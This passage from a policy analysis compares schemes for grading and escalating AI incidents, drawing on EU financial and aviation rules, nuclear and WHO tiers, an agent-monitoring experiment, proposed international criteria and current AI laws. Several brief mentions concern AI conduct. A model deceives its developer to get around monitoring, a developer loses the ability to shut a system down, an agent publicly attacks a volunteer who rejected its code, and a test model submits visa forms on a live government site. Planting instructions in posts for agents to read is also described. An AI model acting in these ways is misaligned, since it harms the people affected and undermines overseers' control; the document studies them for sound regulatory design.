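EU financial rules replace much of this judgement with counts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges financial firms to report major technology incidents, and an AI failure at a bank could be one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" with thresholds on six dimensions:

- **Clients and transactions:** the incident affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them. Similar limits apply to trading partners and transactions.
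- **Reputation:** for example, the media have covered the incident or several clients have complained.
- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports critical functions is down for more than two.
- **Geography:** it has an impact in two or more member states.
- **Data:** damage to data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements, or an intruder gains access that may lead to data losses.
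- **Cost:** the firm's own costs and losses exceed 100,000 euros, or probably will.

To be major, an incident must cross two thresholds and have affected critical services, which include any financial service that requires authorisation. Malicious access that may lead to data losses doesn't need to cross two thresholds. It counts as an effect on critical services, so it is enough on its own.

The two limits on clients allow for firms of different sizes. A firm with 1,000 clients crosses the threshold when an incident affects 101 of them, and a bank with 20 million crosses it at 100,001, or half of one percent. Firms that don't know how many clients were affected must estimate the number from comparable periods.

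Numerical thresholds are easier to check than words like "severe", but counting how many an incident crosses doesn't measure how far it exceeds them. Suppose one bank's AI system charges 101,000 customers the wrong fees for 25 hours, and another's does the same to five million customers for 23 hours. On those figures alone, the smaller incident crosses two thresholds and the larger incident crosses one. The larger incident would almost certainly also bring complaints or cost the bank more than 100,000 euros, so it would be caught under another dimension.

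The rules don't count some of the harm to clients, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy them for AI. The cost threshold covers the firm's losses, including any compensation it pays, but not losses that clients never recover. In the repair example's terms, it is closer to *s* × *H*, the company's share of the harm, than to *H*, the total harm. Under the client threshold, someone who couldn't use an app for an hour counts the same as someone who lost their savings. An AI version would need a separate test of how badly the incident hurt each person.

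### Combining the two scores

Suppose a regulator scores severity and breadth separately, each from 1 to 5. Incident A scores 4 for severity and 2 for breadth, and incident B scores 3 for both. Many people would multiply the two scores, which gives A 8 and B 9, so B ranks higher.

That result depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. The numbers 1 to 5 only put the severity levels in order, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would do so equally well. With those labels, A scores 8 × 2 = 16 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12, so A ranks higher. Multiplying ranks orders two incidents reliably only when one is at least as high as the other on both scales, in which case the multiplication is unnecessary. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating the severity of AI harms purely as an order, because precise scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent.

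Multiplying real quantities, such as the number of victims and their average loss, is fine, but multiplying levels can mislead. Suppose each level, on both scales, stood for ten times as much as the level below. The total harm from A, with levels of 4 and 2, would be proportional to 10⁴ × 10², and the harm from B, with 3 on both scales, to 10³ × 10³. Adding the levels would correctly show that the totals are equal, since both incidents score 6, whereas multiplying them would give A 8 and B 9.

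Other rules disagree about A and B too:

| Rule | A (4, 2) | B (3, 3) | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 8 | 9 | B |
| Multiply after relabelling severity | 16 | 12 | A |
| Take the higher score | 4 | 3 | A |
| Count the scores of 3 or more | 1 | 2 | B |

Ranking an incident by the higher of its severity and breadth scores means that a grave harm still ranks high when it affects only one person. But it gives an incident that scores 4 on one scale and 1 on the other the same rank as an incident that scores 4 on both, and it assumes that a 4 for breadth matters as much as a 4 for severity.

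The same weakness appears when one incident does several kinds of harm. In its survey, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation rules on ten AI incidents. Two of them, a wave of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, each scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none. Under the highest-score rule, both stay at 3 however many categories they affect.

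Counting how many thresholds an incident meets, as DORA does, has the opposite bias, because it tends to rank incidents that are moderately bad in several ways above those that are terrible in one. A regulator can correct this by letting an extreme score on one dimension qualify an incident by itself, as the Commission did for malicious access.

A two-way table has severity levels as rows and breadth levels as columns, and someone decides in advance what response each combination requires, so no arithmetic is needed. For the most severe harm, the table could require a full investigation at every breadth level, with regulators from other countries joining only at the broadest. This would prevent many small losses from outranking a death, which multiplying scores cannot guarantee. People have to agree on responses for 25 cells, and a small difference near a boundary can still change the response.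 But they debate the responses openly, before anyone knows whose incident will be judged, so the table seems the best of the four methods for choosing a tier.

Mengesha and colleagues use a similar grid to follow a type of harm over time. One axis tracks whether exposure is rising or falling, and the other tracks the same for harm per exposure. If both are rising, the type is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm, it is "concentrating" and calls for targeted protection. If the evidence can't establish either trend, they leave the type unclassified. A regulator could likewise leave a score blank instead of guessing.

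### What happened and what could have happened

A near miss has no victims, so every rule above would give it the lowest score. EU aviation authorities instead score the accident that the event could have become. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out their method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has two parts.

Assessors first identify the worst likely accident and give it a letter, based mainly on how many people it could have killed. The highest letter, X, is for accidents with more than 100 possible deaths, and I is for accidents with one. Assessors then work out how close the event came to that accident by looking at eight barriers, each with a weight. Sound design of aircraft and infrastructure has a weight of 5, a working warning system has a weight of 3, and a late recovery by the crew has a weight of 1. Assessors add the weight of the barrier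 that stopped the event to the weights of any later barriers that remained, and convert the sum into a score from 0 to 9, where a lower score means the event came closer to the accident.

Suppose two full airliners nearly collide on a runway, and one crew brakes at the last moment. The crew's recovery contributes 1. The only later barrier that applies, "protections", includes luck ("providence") and adds at most 1 more. A sum of 1 or 2 converts to a score of 1, so the event is rated X1, in the high-risk band. If an alarm had stopped the aircraft earlier, with both later barriers intact, the sum would have been 5 and the event would have been rated X3, in the middle band.

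The scheme also gives each result a value, meant as a magnitude rather than a rank, so that authorities can add up many events. An X1 is worth 100,000, an X3 is worth 1,000, and an I0, an accident on the ground that kills one worker, is worth 10,000. The near miss on the runway therefore counts ten times as much as the worker's death, although it hurt nobody. But people chose these values, including the ratio of 100 to 1 between an X0, where the deadliest kind of accident actually happens, and the worker's death.

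The same method can be tried on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On 31 January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz told its operator that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million tokens that gave control of agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some containing passwords to other services. The operator fixed the last fault a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

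Gomez and colleagues rate the realised severity at 2 to 3 and the potential severity at 4 to 5. The realised rating fits the MIT definitions, under which a breach of 35,000 people's data is Substantial, or level 3. This rating depends on counting people instead of agents. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, and counting each agent as a person would have put the breach above a million people and made it Severe.

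In aviation terms, few barriers remained. The Wiz researchers found the way in within minutes, while browsing the site like ordinary users. An attacker could have taken over any account, or edited posts to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read them. This seems to have been avoided mainly because honest researchers found the flaw first, which is close to what the aviation scheme calls providence.

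The upper end of the potential rating is harder to defend. A Severe financial loss starts at $100 million, or about $5,900 per owner. Attackers might conceivably have caused that much damage by using stolen passwords on other services. A Catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion, or nearly $6 million per owner, so a 5 is plausible only if the harm could have spread far beyond Moltbook's users. Under the aviation scheme, assessors must consider the worst *likely* accident and choose from ten listed types, which limits such guesses. Raters of AI near misses need a similar list because without one they could give a 5 to almost anything connected to the internet.

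A regulator can keep both scores and use them for different purposes. The realised score of 2 to 3 shows how much help Moltbook's users needed, which was mostly a warning and new passwords. The potential score is a better guide to how long investigators should spend finding out why the database was open.

### Harm that can't be undone, and people at greater risk

Two incidents with the same scores may differ in whether anyone can repair the harm. An airline can refund a wrong fare, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. Gomez and colleagues check in turn whether responders can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the state of society. Moltbook's operator closed the database within hours and could replace the tokens, but could not have made the private messages private again if someone had copied them.

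This adjustment risks counting the same fact twice. For example, the severity scale already reflects that death is irreversible. Adjusting for irreversibility is most useful where the scale measures something else, such as the number of people affected by a data breach.

Severity also depends on who is affected. Gomez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different risk to a user with psychosis than to other users, and that existing severity scales don't adjust for this. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to grade incidents. Adjusting for vulnerability could also count the same fact twice. If a vulnerable user has already been harmed, a rater can grade the harm itself. Vulnerability is more useful for judging potential severity, before anyone knows who will be hurt, and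 for adjusting scales based on financial loss, since losing 500 dollars may be a nuisance to one person but cause another to lose their home.

### Unlike harms on one scale

Mylius's levels are meant to compare incidents within a category, such as one financial loss with another. Mylius doesn't claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another, but a rule that moves any incident at level 4 to a higher tier treats the levels as equal across categories. Under such a rule, a loss of $100 million would bring in more oversight than 50 deaths, because the loss is rated Severe and the deaths only Substantial.

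Training raters would not remove this problem, because it comes from where the scale's designers set the thresholds. Gomez and colleagues accept that their own thresholds contain value judgements, and warn that numerical thresholds suit deaths and property damage better than harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups. Severity ratings can also depend on who the rater is. *DisaBench* cites earlier research in which people closer to a social group saw harms to that group as more severe.

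A regulator can avoid some comparisons between kinds of harm by setting a separate threshold for each. One death, a set financial loss, or a breach of a set number of medical records could each trigger a full investigation, without any claim that the three are equally bad. The regulator would still have to compare them when two incidents needed the same investigators. Legislators, or a regulator that answers to them, should decide in public how to weigh these harms, because a person who rates an incident's severity has no authority to decide how many dollars a death is worth.

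## How does tiered activation work?

An incident's score only has an effect if someone acts on it, so in tiered activation, organisations decide beforehand which events should raise the level of response, who can raise it, and what people are then allowed to do.

Suppose 300 clinics use an AI assistant that suggests drug doses for children. After an update, the assistant starts treating weights entered in pounds as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 300 milligrams of a drug given at 15 milligrams per kilogram, but the assistant suggests 660 milligrams. A pharmacist at one clinic notices the error.

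### From baseline to stepping down

The pharmacist's check and the clinic's logs are part of baseline oversight. What she finds may meet a *trigger*, a condition that moves an incident to a given tier. A wrong dose reaching a patient could be one. A *pre-harm trigger* applies before anyone has confirmed harm. An example would be other clinics running the same faulty version.

A named person then declares the tier, because a committee might need a day to meet and its members may each assume that someone else will act. The named person needs a deputy, since incidents also happen at weekends.

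The declaration starts actions that everyone agreed on in advance, such as saving the logs, switching off the dosing function and calling the developer. It may also grant new powers, such as a regulator's right to demand the developer's records or order a suspension.

The declaration also sets a time for review, when the person in charge looks at what responders have learned and can raise, keep or lower the tier. *Stepping down* means moving the incident to a lower tier and ending the powers that came with the higher one. For example, a regulator that gained access to the developer's records under the higher tier loses that access when the incident is stepped down.

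### Why each tier needs an expiry rule

People who gain a power often have reasons to keep it. It may be useful for something else, and an official who gives it up will take the blame if the harm returns.

In 1973 a US Senate committee reported that four presidential declarations of emergency were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. But renewal proved easy. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, when militants were holding American diplomats hostage, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years after the hostages came home in January 1981. The Act also required both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither voted on ending one until 2019.

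The French government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. It ended two years later, just after a new law made several of its powers permanent.

These are national security cases, and a long emergency can be justified. US relations with Iran, for example, did not return to normal in 1981. But the American case suggests that an expiry date does little when the person who holds the power can renew it alone. An AI regulator's extra powers would be easier to end if a different body had to approve each extension and the regulator had to give fresh reasons each time.

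Automatic expiry can also be dangerous. If an order to suspend the dosing assistant lapsed on a Sunday because an official was ill, clinics could have the faulty version back on Monday. One solution is to end access to records on a fixed date but keep a stop on a dangerous function in place until the developer passes an agreed test. The developer would need the right to have that test done promptly.

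### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have used tiers for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires four emergency classes, which NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes roughly as follows:

| Class | Situation | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | The plant's safety could degrade | Staff make ready and handle information systematically |
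| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out and evacuation staff report for duty |
| General emergency | The reactor core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

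A nuclear plant can declare even the highest emergency class without anyone being hurt, because the triggers, called emergency action levels, include readings such as the pressure inside the containment building. Under the NRC's rules, the plant's owner agrees on the initial levels with state and local governments, the NRC approves them, and the owner reviews them with those governments every year. The emergency plan must also state what authority the person who takes charge will have.

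As of August 2026, a plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have readings showing that an action level has been passed. It must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration, and further NRC guidance allows it at most an hour to notify the NRC. Alerting nearby residents should take about another 15 minutes. If the declaration, the notification of local authorities and the alert each took the full 15 minutes, and officials decided immediately to alert residents, residents would hear of an urgent danger about 45 minutes after the first reading.

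The 15-minute limit on declaring an emergency had been a guideline since 1995 and became a requirement only in 2011. The NRC explained the change in the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal. Plants had done well in drills, but the NRC found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant had declared an emergency too late or not at all. Although none of these events required measures to protect the public, the gap between drills and real events suggests that exercises alone may not show whether an AI company is ready for an incident.

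Operators declare emergencies at their own plant, so they have a reason to wait and hope they won't need to. The rules therefore forbid them to use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid declaring. But they may delay the declaration to do something more urgent for public safety, provided that state and local authorities can still act in time.

AI companies could copy the deadlines and the ban on grace periods more easily than the triggers. This is because nobody knows what rate of strange answers from a chatbot comes before a death, whereas engineers know how pressure in a containment building relates to danger.

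### Disease outbreaks

Health authorities also deal with dangers that instruments don't measure. They use a short list and a test under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country.

The list has four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A country must immediately report a single case of any of them to the World Health Organization (WHO), whatever the context, as a WHO briefing explains. For other events, officials work through the flowchart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, which has four questions:

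1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must report an event if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would be both serious and unusual, so a country would have to report it even if it had not spread. Food poisoning at a large wedding might be serious, but the answers to the other three questions would normally be no. If an event doesn't meet the threshold, officials following the flowchart reassess it when they know more.

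The list is fast to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it covers only dangers that someone has already recognised. The test can catch a new disease, though it requires officials to judge what counts as "serious" when their country's trade may depend on the answer.

The reporting deadlines are also much longer than at a nuclear plant. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, countries have 24 hours to report a qualifying event after assessing it. Another part of the Regulations gives national authorities 48 hours to assess urgent reports, so WHO might learn of an outbreak three days after they do.

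WHO's director-general decides whether a reported event is an international emergency, after advice from a committee of experts. If it is, the director-general can issue temporary recommendations to countries, which expire after three months unless WHO extends them. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than ten years later. Polio was still spreading, so the renewals may have been right, but they show that an emergency can become routine even with a three-month limit.

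### Levels inside one organisation

A company can use the same logic for its own AI systems. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, to AI agents. They grade each fault that their monitoring software finds at one of four levels:

- L1, catastrophic: the fault compromises the whole process. Staff hear of it immediately and automated processing stops.
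- L2, critical: the results are materially wrong or miss something significant. A person must review them before anyone relies on them.
- L3, marginal: the results are worse but usable. People check samples from time to time.
- L4, negligible: software deals with the fault, or it waits.

Boston and colleagues tested tiered activation on an AI agent that audits company accounts. The agent processed documents from 120 fictional companies in 220 runs, 100 of which contained one planted error, such as a wrong total. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 243 findings at L2 to people and left the other 10,210, all at L3, to automated tracking. Reviewers therefore had 43 times fewer findings to read. No finding reached L1, so the experiment did not test a halt.

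The smaller workload doesn't show that the sorting was right. Hidden files in the simulation doubled one monitor's expected document count, which caused 220 of the 243 findings at L2. Only 23 findings about the agent itself went to a person. The monitors also couldn't distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues blame defects in the agent that they had known about from the start, one of which made it read every document as an invoice.

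That defect accounted for 10,057 of the L3 findings. L3 looks like *under-classification*, a lower tier than the true severity and breadth call for, because the defect helped to hide all 100 planted errors and L2 is supposed to cover faults that miss something significant. The monitor reported the defect in every run, so it was easy to spot in the findings. But the rules graded each finding separately, so repeated findings could not escalate it to a person. Nobody sampled the L3 findings either, although the definition of L3 calls for it. A rule that moved a fault up a level after a set number of recurrences would have caught this defect.

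The experiment covered one agent and artificial documents, so the 43-fold saving may not carry over to other systems.

### Eight criteria for an international response

At the other end of the scale, governments need to know when an AI incident is too much for one country to handle. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for this decision, with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries mobilise together, "alert" means that they share information or offer help, and "discard" means that there is no international response, though a national regulator may still act.

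| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | No field is excluded, so always continue |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm in any single category reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? | If so, escalate |
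| 6 | Does the incident's spread call for international coordination? | If so, escalate, or in milder cases alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Criterion 3 works like WHO's list of diseases, which Gomez and colleagues call its clearest precedent. It covers three events: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) when nobody has confirmed containment, and a developer's loss of the ability to correct a system or shut it down. Each can trigger a response before harm occurs. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that these events leave little time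 to intervene and that no single party sees the whole path from cause to harm. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but not what they do with it.

Criterion 4 sets a rule for counting repeated incidents, which the auditing experiment lacked. Incidents count together if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, and happen within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days if they share a type of use or user, and about 90 days if different models show the same harmful behaviour. These windows can separate related incidents: Gomez and colleagues found that in a long-running Russian influence campaign, a link discovered late could fall outside the window, and the flowchart has no way to reopen it.

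Under criterion 6, an incident escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries. If the harm is spreading across a border but nobody has confirmed it in a second country, the incident escalates if another country must help contain it or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it gets an alert.

This criterion has no minimum severity. Read literally, it would trigger an international mobilisation if an AI system cost one person in France and one in Canada ten dollars each. That would be *over-classification*, which means assigning an incident a higher tier than its true severity and breadth warrant. A sensible official would ignore the rule in such a case, but adding a minimum would be better.

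The eight criteria serve only as the trigger in the activation sequence. Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institutions would be responsible, and none of the criteria determines when an escalated incident returns to a lower tier.

### The ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five escalated, two led to alerts, and they discarded three:

| Incident | Outcome |
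|---|---|
| State-linked Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
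| A linked network published propaganda for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |
| Moltbook left its database open | Alert |
| An AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard |
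| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

They also changed some of the facts to see what would make each case escalate. If an AI system had helped to make the ricin, criterion 3 would have escalated the plot immediately. If criminals had used Moltbook's exposed credentials to move money, that case would have escalated too.

The exercise was useful for finding gaps, but it can't show that the criteria are accurate. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers, and no outside panel had decided beforehand which incidents deserved an international response. They also worked from published accounts after the event, with time to think. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and recommend exercises with a wider group. Two of the ten cases also overlap, because the propaganda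 network was part of the Russian campaign.

Even the assessors didn't always follow the flowchart. They discarded the targeting systems incident because the systems were military, although criterion 2 doesn't exclude any field. They rated its severity at 5, so the written criteria would have escalated it. Discarding the ricin plot is doubtful too, because criterion 1 keeps a case open while the evidence about AI's role is weak. Applied as written, the criteria would produce six escalations, two alerts and at most two discards.

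### Why did the deepfakes escalate?

Criterion 5 requires a score of 4 in a single category. Neither the sexualised images nor the psychological harm scored above 3 in any category, so Criterion 5 shouldn't have escalated either of them. Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what escalated them.

According to one passage, the images meet criterion 5 once their harm is added up. According to another in the same chapter, both incidents qualify because they spread across borders, so the severity criterion hardly works for this type of harm. The appendix rates the combined severity of the images at 3 and of the psychological harm at 4, but the discussion of the findings rates the images at 4 to 5.

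Part of the confusion may come from two meanings of "combined". Assessors can add up all the victims within one category, as criterion 4 requires, but if the total reaches level 4, that category is itself at level 4. They can also add different kinds of harm together, such as privacy and psychological harm, but the flowchart has no method for that. A combined 4 with no category at 4 could come only from adding across categories or from an overall impression.

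Both incidents seem to have escalated under criterion 6, since that explanation best fits the rules. The evidence is strong for the images, because regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations. It is weaker for the psychological harm, because the documented deaths and lawsuits are mostly American, and Gomez and colleagues inferred harm elsewhere from the chatbots' worldwide use.

Either account leads to escalation, but the reason matters to anyone who wants to reuse the criteria. If a national regulator copied criterion 5 for its own tiers and the same flood of images circulated in only one country, the incident would stay at 3 because there would be no cross-border spread to raise it. The reason also affects stepping down. Responders can lower a tier raised for severity once the harm has shrunk enough, but if the tier was raised because the incident crossed a border, they have to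 wait until only one country still needs help.

### The dosing error at three tiers

The invented dosing error shows how the pieces could fit together. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Tier | Trigger | Who joins | What they may order | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one clinic | A wrong dose has reached a patient | The clinic's safety lead and the developer's support team | The safety lead can stop staff using the dosing function and have them recheck recent prescriptions | After 3 days, unless the clinic's director extends it |
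| 2: 300 clinics | The faulty version is running at 10 or more clinics | The developer's incident team and the national regulator | The regulator can suspend the dosing function nationwide, demand records and have clinics trace patients | Access to records ends after 30 days; the suspension ends when a repaired version passes an agreed test |
| 3: two countries | The faulty version is running in a second country | The second country's regulator | Each regulator can give orders in its own country, and they can share records and issue a joint warning | After 14 days, unless both regulators agree to extend it |

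The pharmacist tells the safety lead, who declares tier 1 and switches off the dosing function at that clinic. The developer then checks its release records and finds the same version at all 300 clinics.

The regulator's duty officer can declare tier 2 straight away, even though no other clinic has complained, because the trigger is the presence of the faulty version. If each clinic gets two wrong suggestions a day, a day's delay affects two children at tier 1 and up to 600 at tier 2. The duty officer should therefore have a much shorter deadline than the safety lead, perhaps an hour. Choosing a tier is harder when the release records are missing or the cause is unclear.

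A day later, the developer finds the faulty version at 40 clinics across the border. The second country's regulator joins, although nobody there has reported a harmed child. Under the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues, the incident might lead only to an alert at this stage. If the developer can switch off the function everywhere remotely, no foreign authority has to help contain the fault, so the incident would escalate only if the harm were irreversible or someone confirmed that a child in the second country had been harmed. The invented tier 3 starts earlier because local clinics have to find the children who have already had the wrong dose, and the developer can't do that.

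Oversight steps down in stages. Tier 3 and its record sharing end when both countries have traced their patients. The first regulator keeps the suspension until the repaired version gives correct doses in 1,000 test cases, half with weights in pounds and half in kilograms. Tier 2 then ends, and the clinics return to baseline oversight. If the regulator wants every dosing assistant to pass such a test, it should propose an ordinary rule and let developers and clinics comment on it.

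## How far do current AI rules scale with the incident?

Current AI laws mostly require companies to report certain events, and a more severe or widespread event usually only shortens the deadline. None works quite like the dosing example, in which a wider fault brought in more regulators and gave them new powers.

| Rule and who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | What else changes with severity or breadth |
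|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | A breach of fundamental rights brings in the bodies that protect them |
| EU Code of Practice: the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Nothing |
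| California's SB 53: frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The urgent report can go to a different authority |
| New York's RAISE Act: frontier models | As in California | 72 hours | Nothing |
| China's cybersecurity reporting measures: network operators, including AI services | Outages, data leaks and losses above set sizes | 1 to 4 hours | Reports of graver incidents go up to national authorities |
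| US federal task force: AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Nothing announced |

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, so the two state laws cover only a few developers.

### Two, ten or fifteen days in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident, after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

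The reporting deadlines follow severity only loosely. A provider has ten days to report a death but two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, even if the disruption hurts nobody. This difference may make sense if the shorter deadline is meant for events that authorities can still contain. But the deadline is the same for one death as for 500, unless something else about the incident shortens it.

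The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", the closest Article 73 comes to a test of breadth. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the definition. It covers unlawful conduct that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where the conduct began or the company is based. It also covers the same operator causing similar harm in at least three member states at once.

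This test depends on how many countries are affected, not how many people. A fault that affects ten million people in Germany alone would not meet it, but one that affects a few thousand people across three countries could. The conduct must also break EU law, so a provider may have to settle a difficult legal question within two days.

Article 73 shortens the deadline for a widespread infringement, but only for the serious incident report it already requires. A provider could therefore argue that a widespread infringement needs no report until it has led to death, injury or another listed harm, even though the definition of widespread infringement includes likely harm.

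Guidance from the European Commission could settle this, but it is late. The Commission had until August 2025 to publish it and instead took comments on a draft until November 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but that version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

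Article 73 itself had the same start date, 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, however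 severe the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The gap below California's threshold

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has a narrower trigger. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
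- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only some causes count, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

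Suppose someone uses a frontier model's help to make a nerve agent that seriously injures 40 people. Nobody stole the weights, the developer kept control of the model, and the model didn't deceive anyone. On the natural reading of the law, the developer doesn't have to report the attack, because it injured no more than 50 people. The dosing error wouldn't be reportable even if it killed 60 children, because a wrong dose isn't one of the listed causes.

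New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, has the same gap. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* gives the Act's reporting deadline as 72 hours. This is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

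A high threshold keeps the burden low and leaves ordinary accidents to product liability and sector regulators. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators write stricter rules, and a high threshold serves that purpose poorly. Disasters that kill more than 50 people are rare, so a threshold at that level will produce very little evidence, and much of it will come too late. Evidence from smaller events with the same causes would be more useful.

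### China's four grades

China has the most explicit grading. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, network operators must grade cybersecurity incidents as general, relatively major, major or particularly major. A leak of personal data is relatively major if it affects one million people, major at 10 million and particularly major at 100 million. The corresponding thresholds for direct financial losses are 5 million, 20 million and 100 million yuan.

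In China, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident graded "relatively major" or higher within one hour, and most other companies must do so within four. If the incident is graded "major" or higher, the provincial officials who receive a company's report must pass it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within another hour. The grade therefore determines which level of government is told about the incident. This is closer to adding layers of oversight than anything in the European or American rules.

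The measures apply to AI services because a company that runs an online service is a network operator, but they are about damage to networks, systems and data. A chatbot leak of two million users' personal data would be a relatively major incident. The measures probably wouldn't apply if the chatbot gave that many users dangerous medical advice while working normally.

### Washington in October 2026

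Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents with their models at once and to repair any damage quickly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the demand isn't limited to systems that outperform humans.

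The demand appears to set no severity threshold. Taken literally, it applies equally to the visa forms, none of which the State Department processed, and to an attack on a power grid. That may change, because the task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

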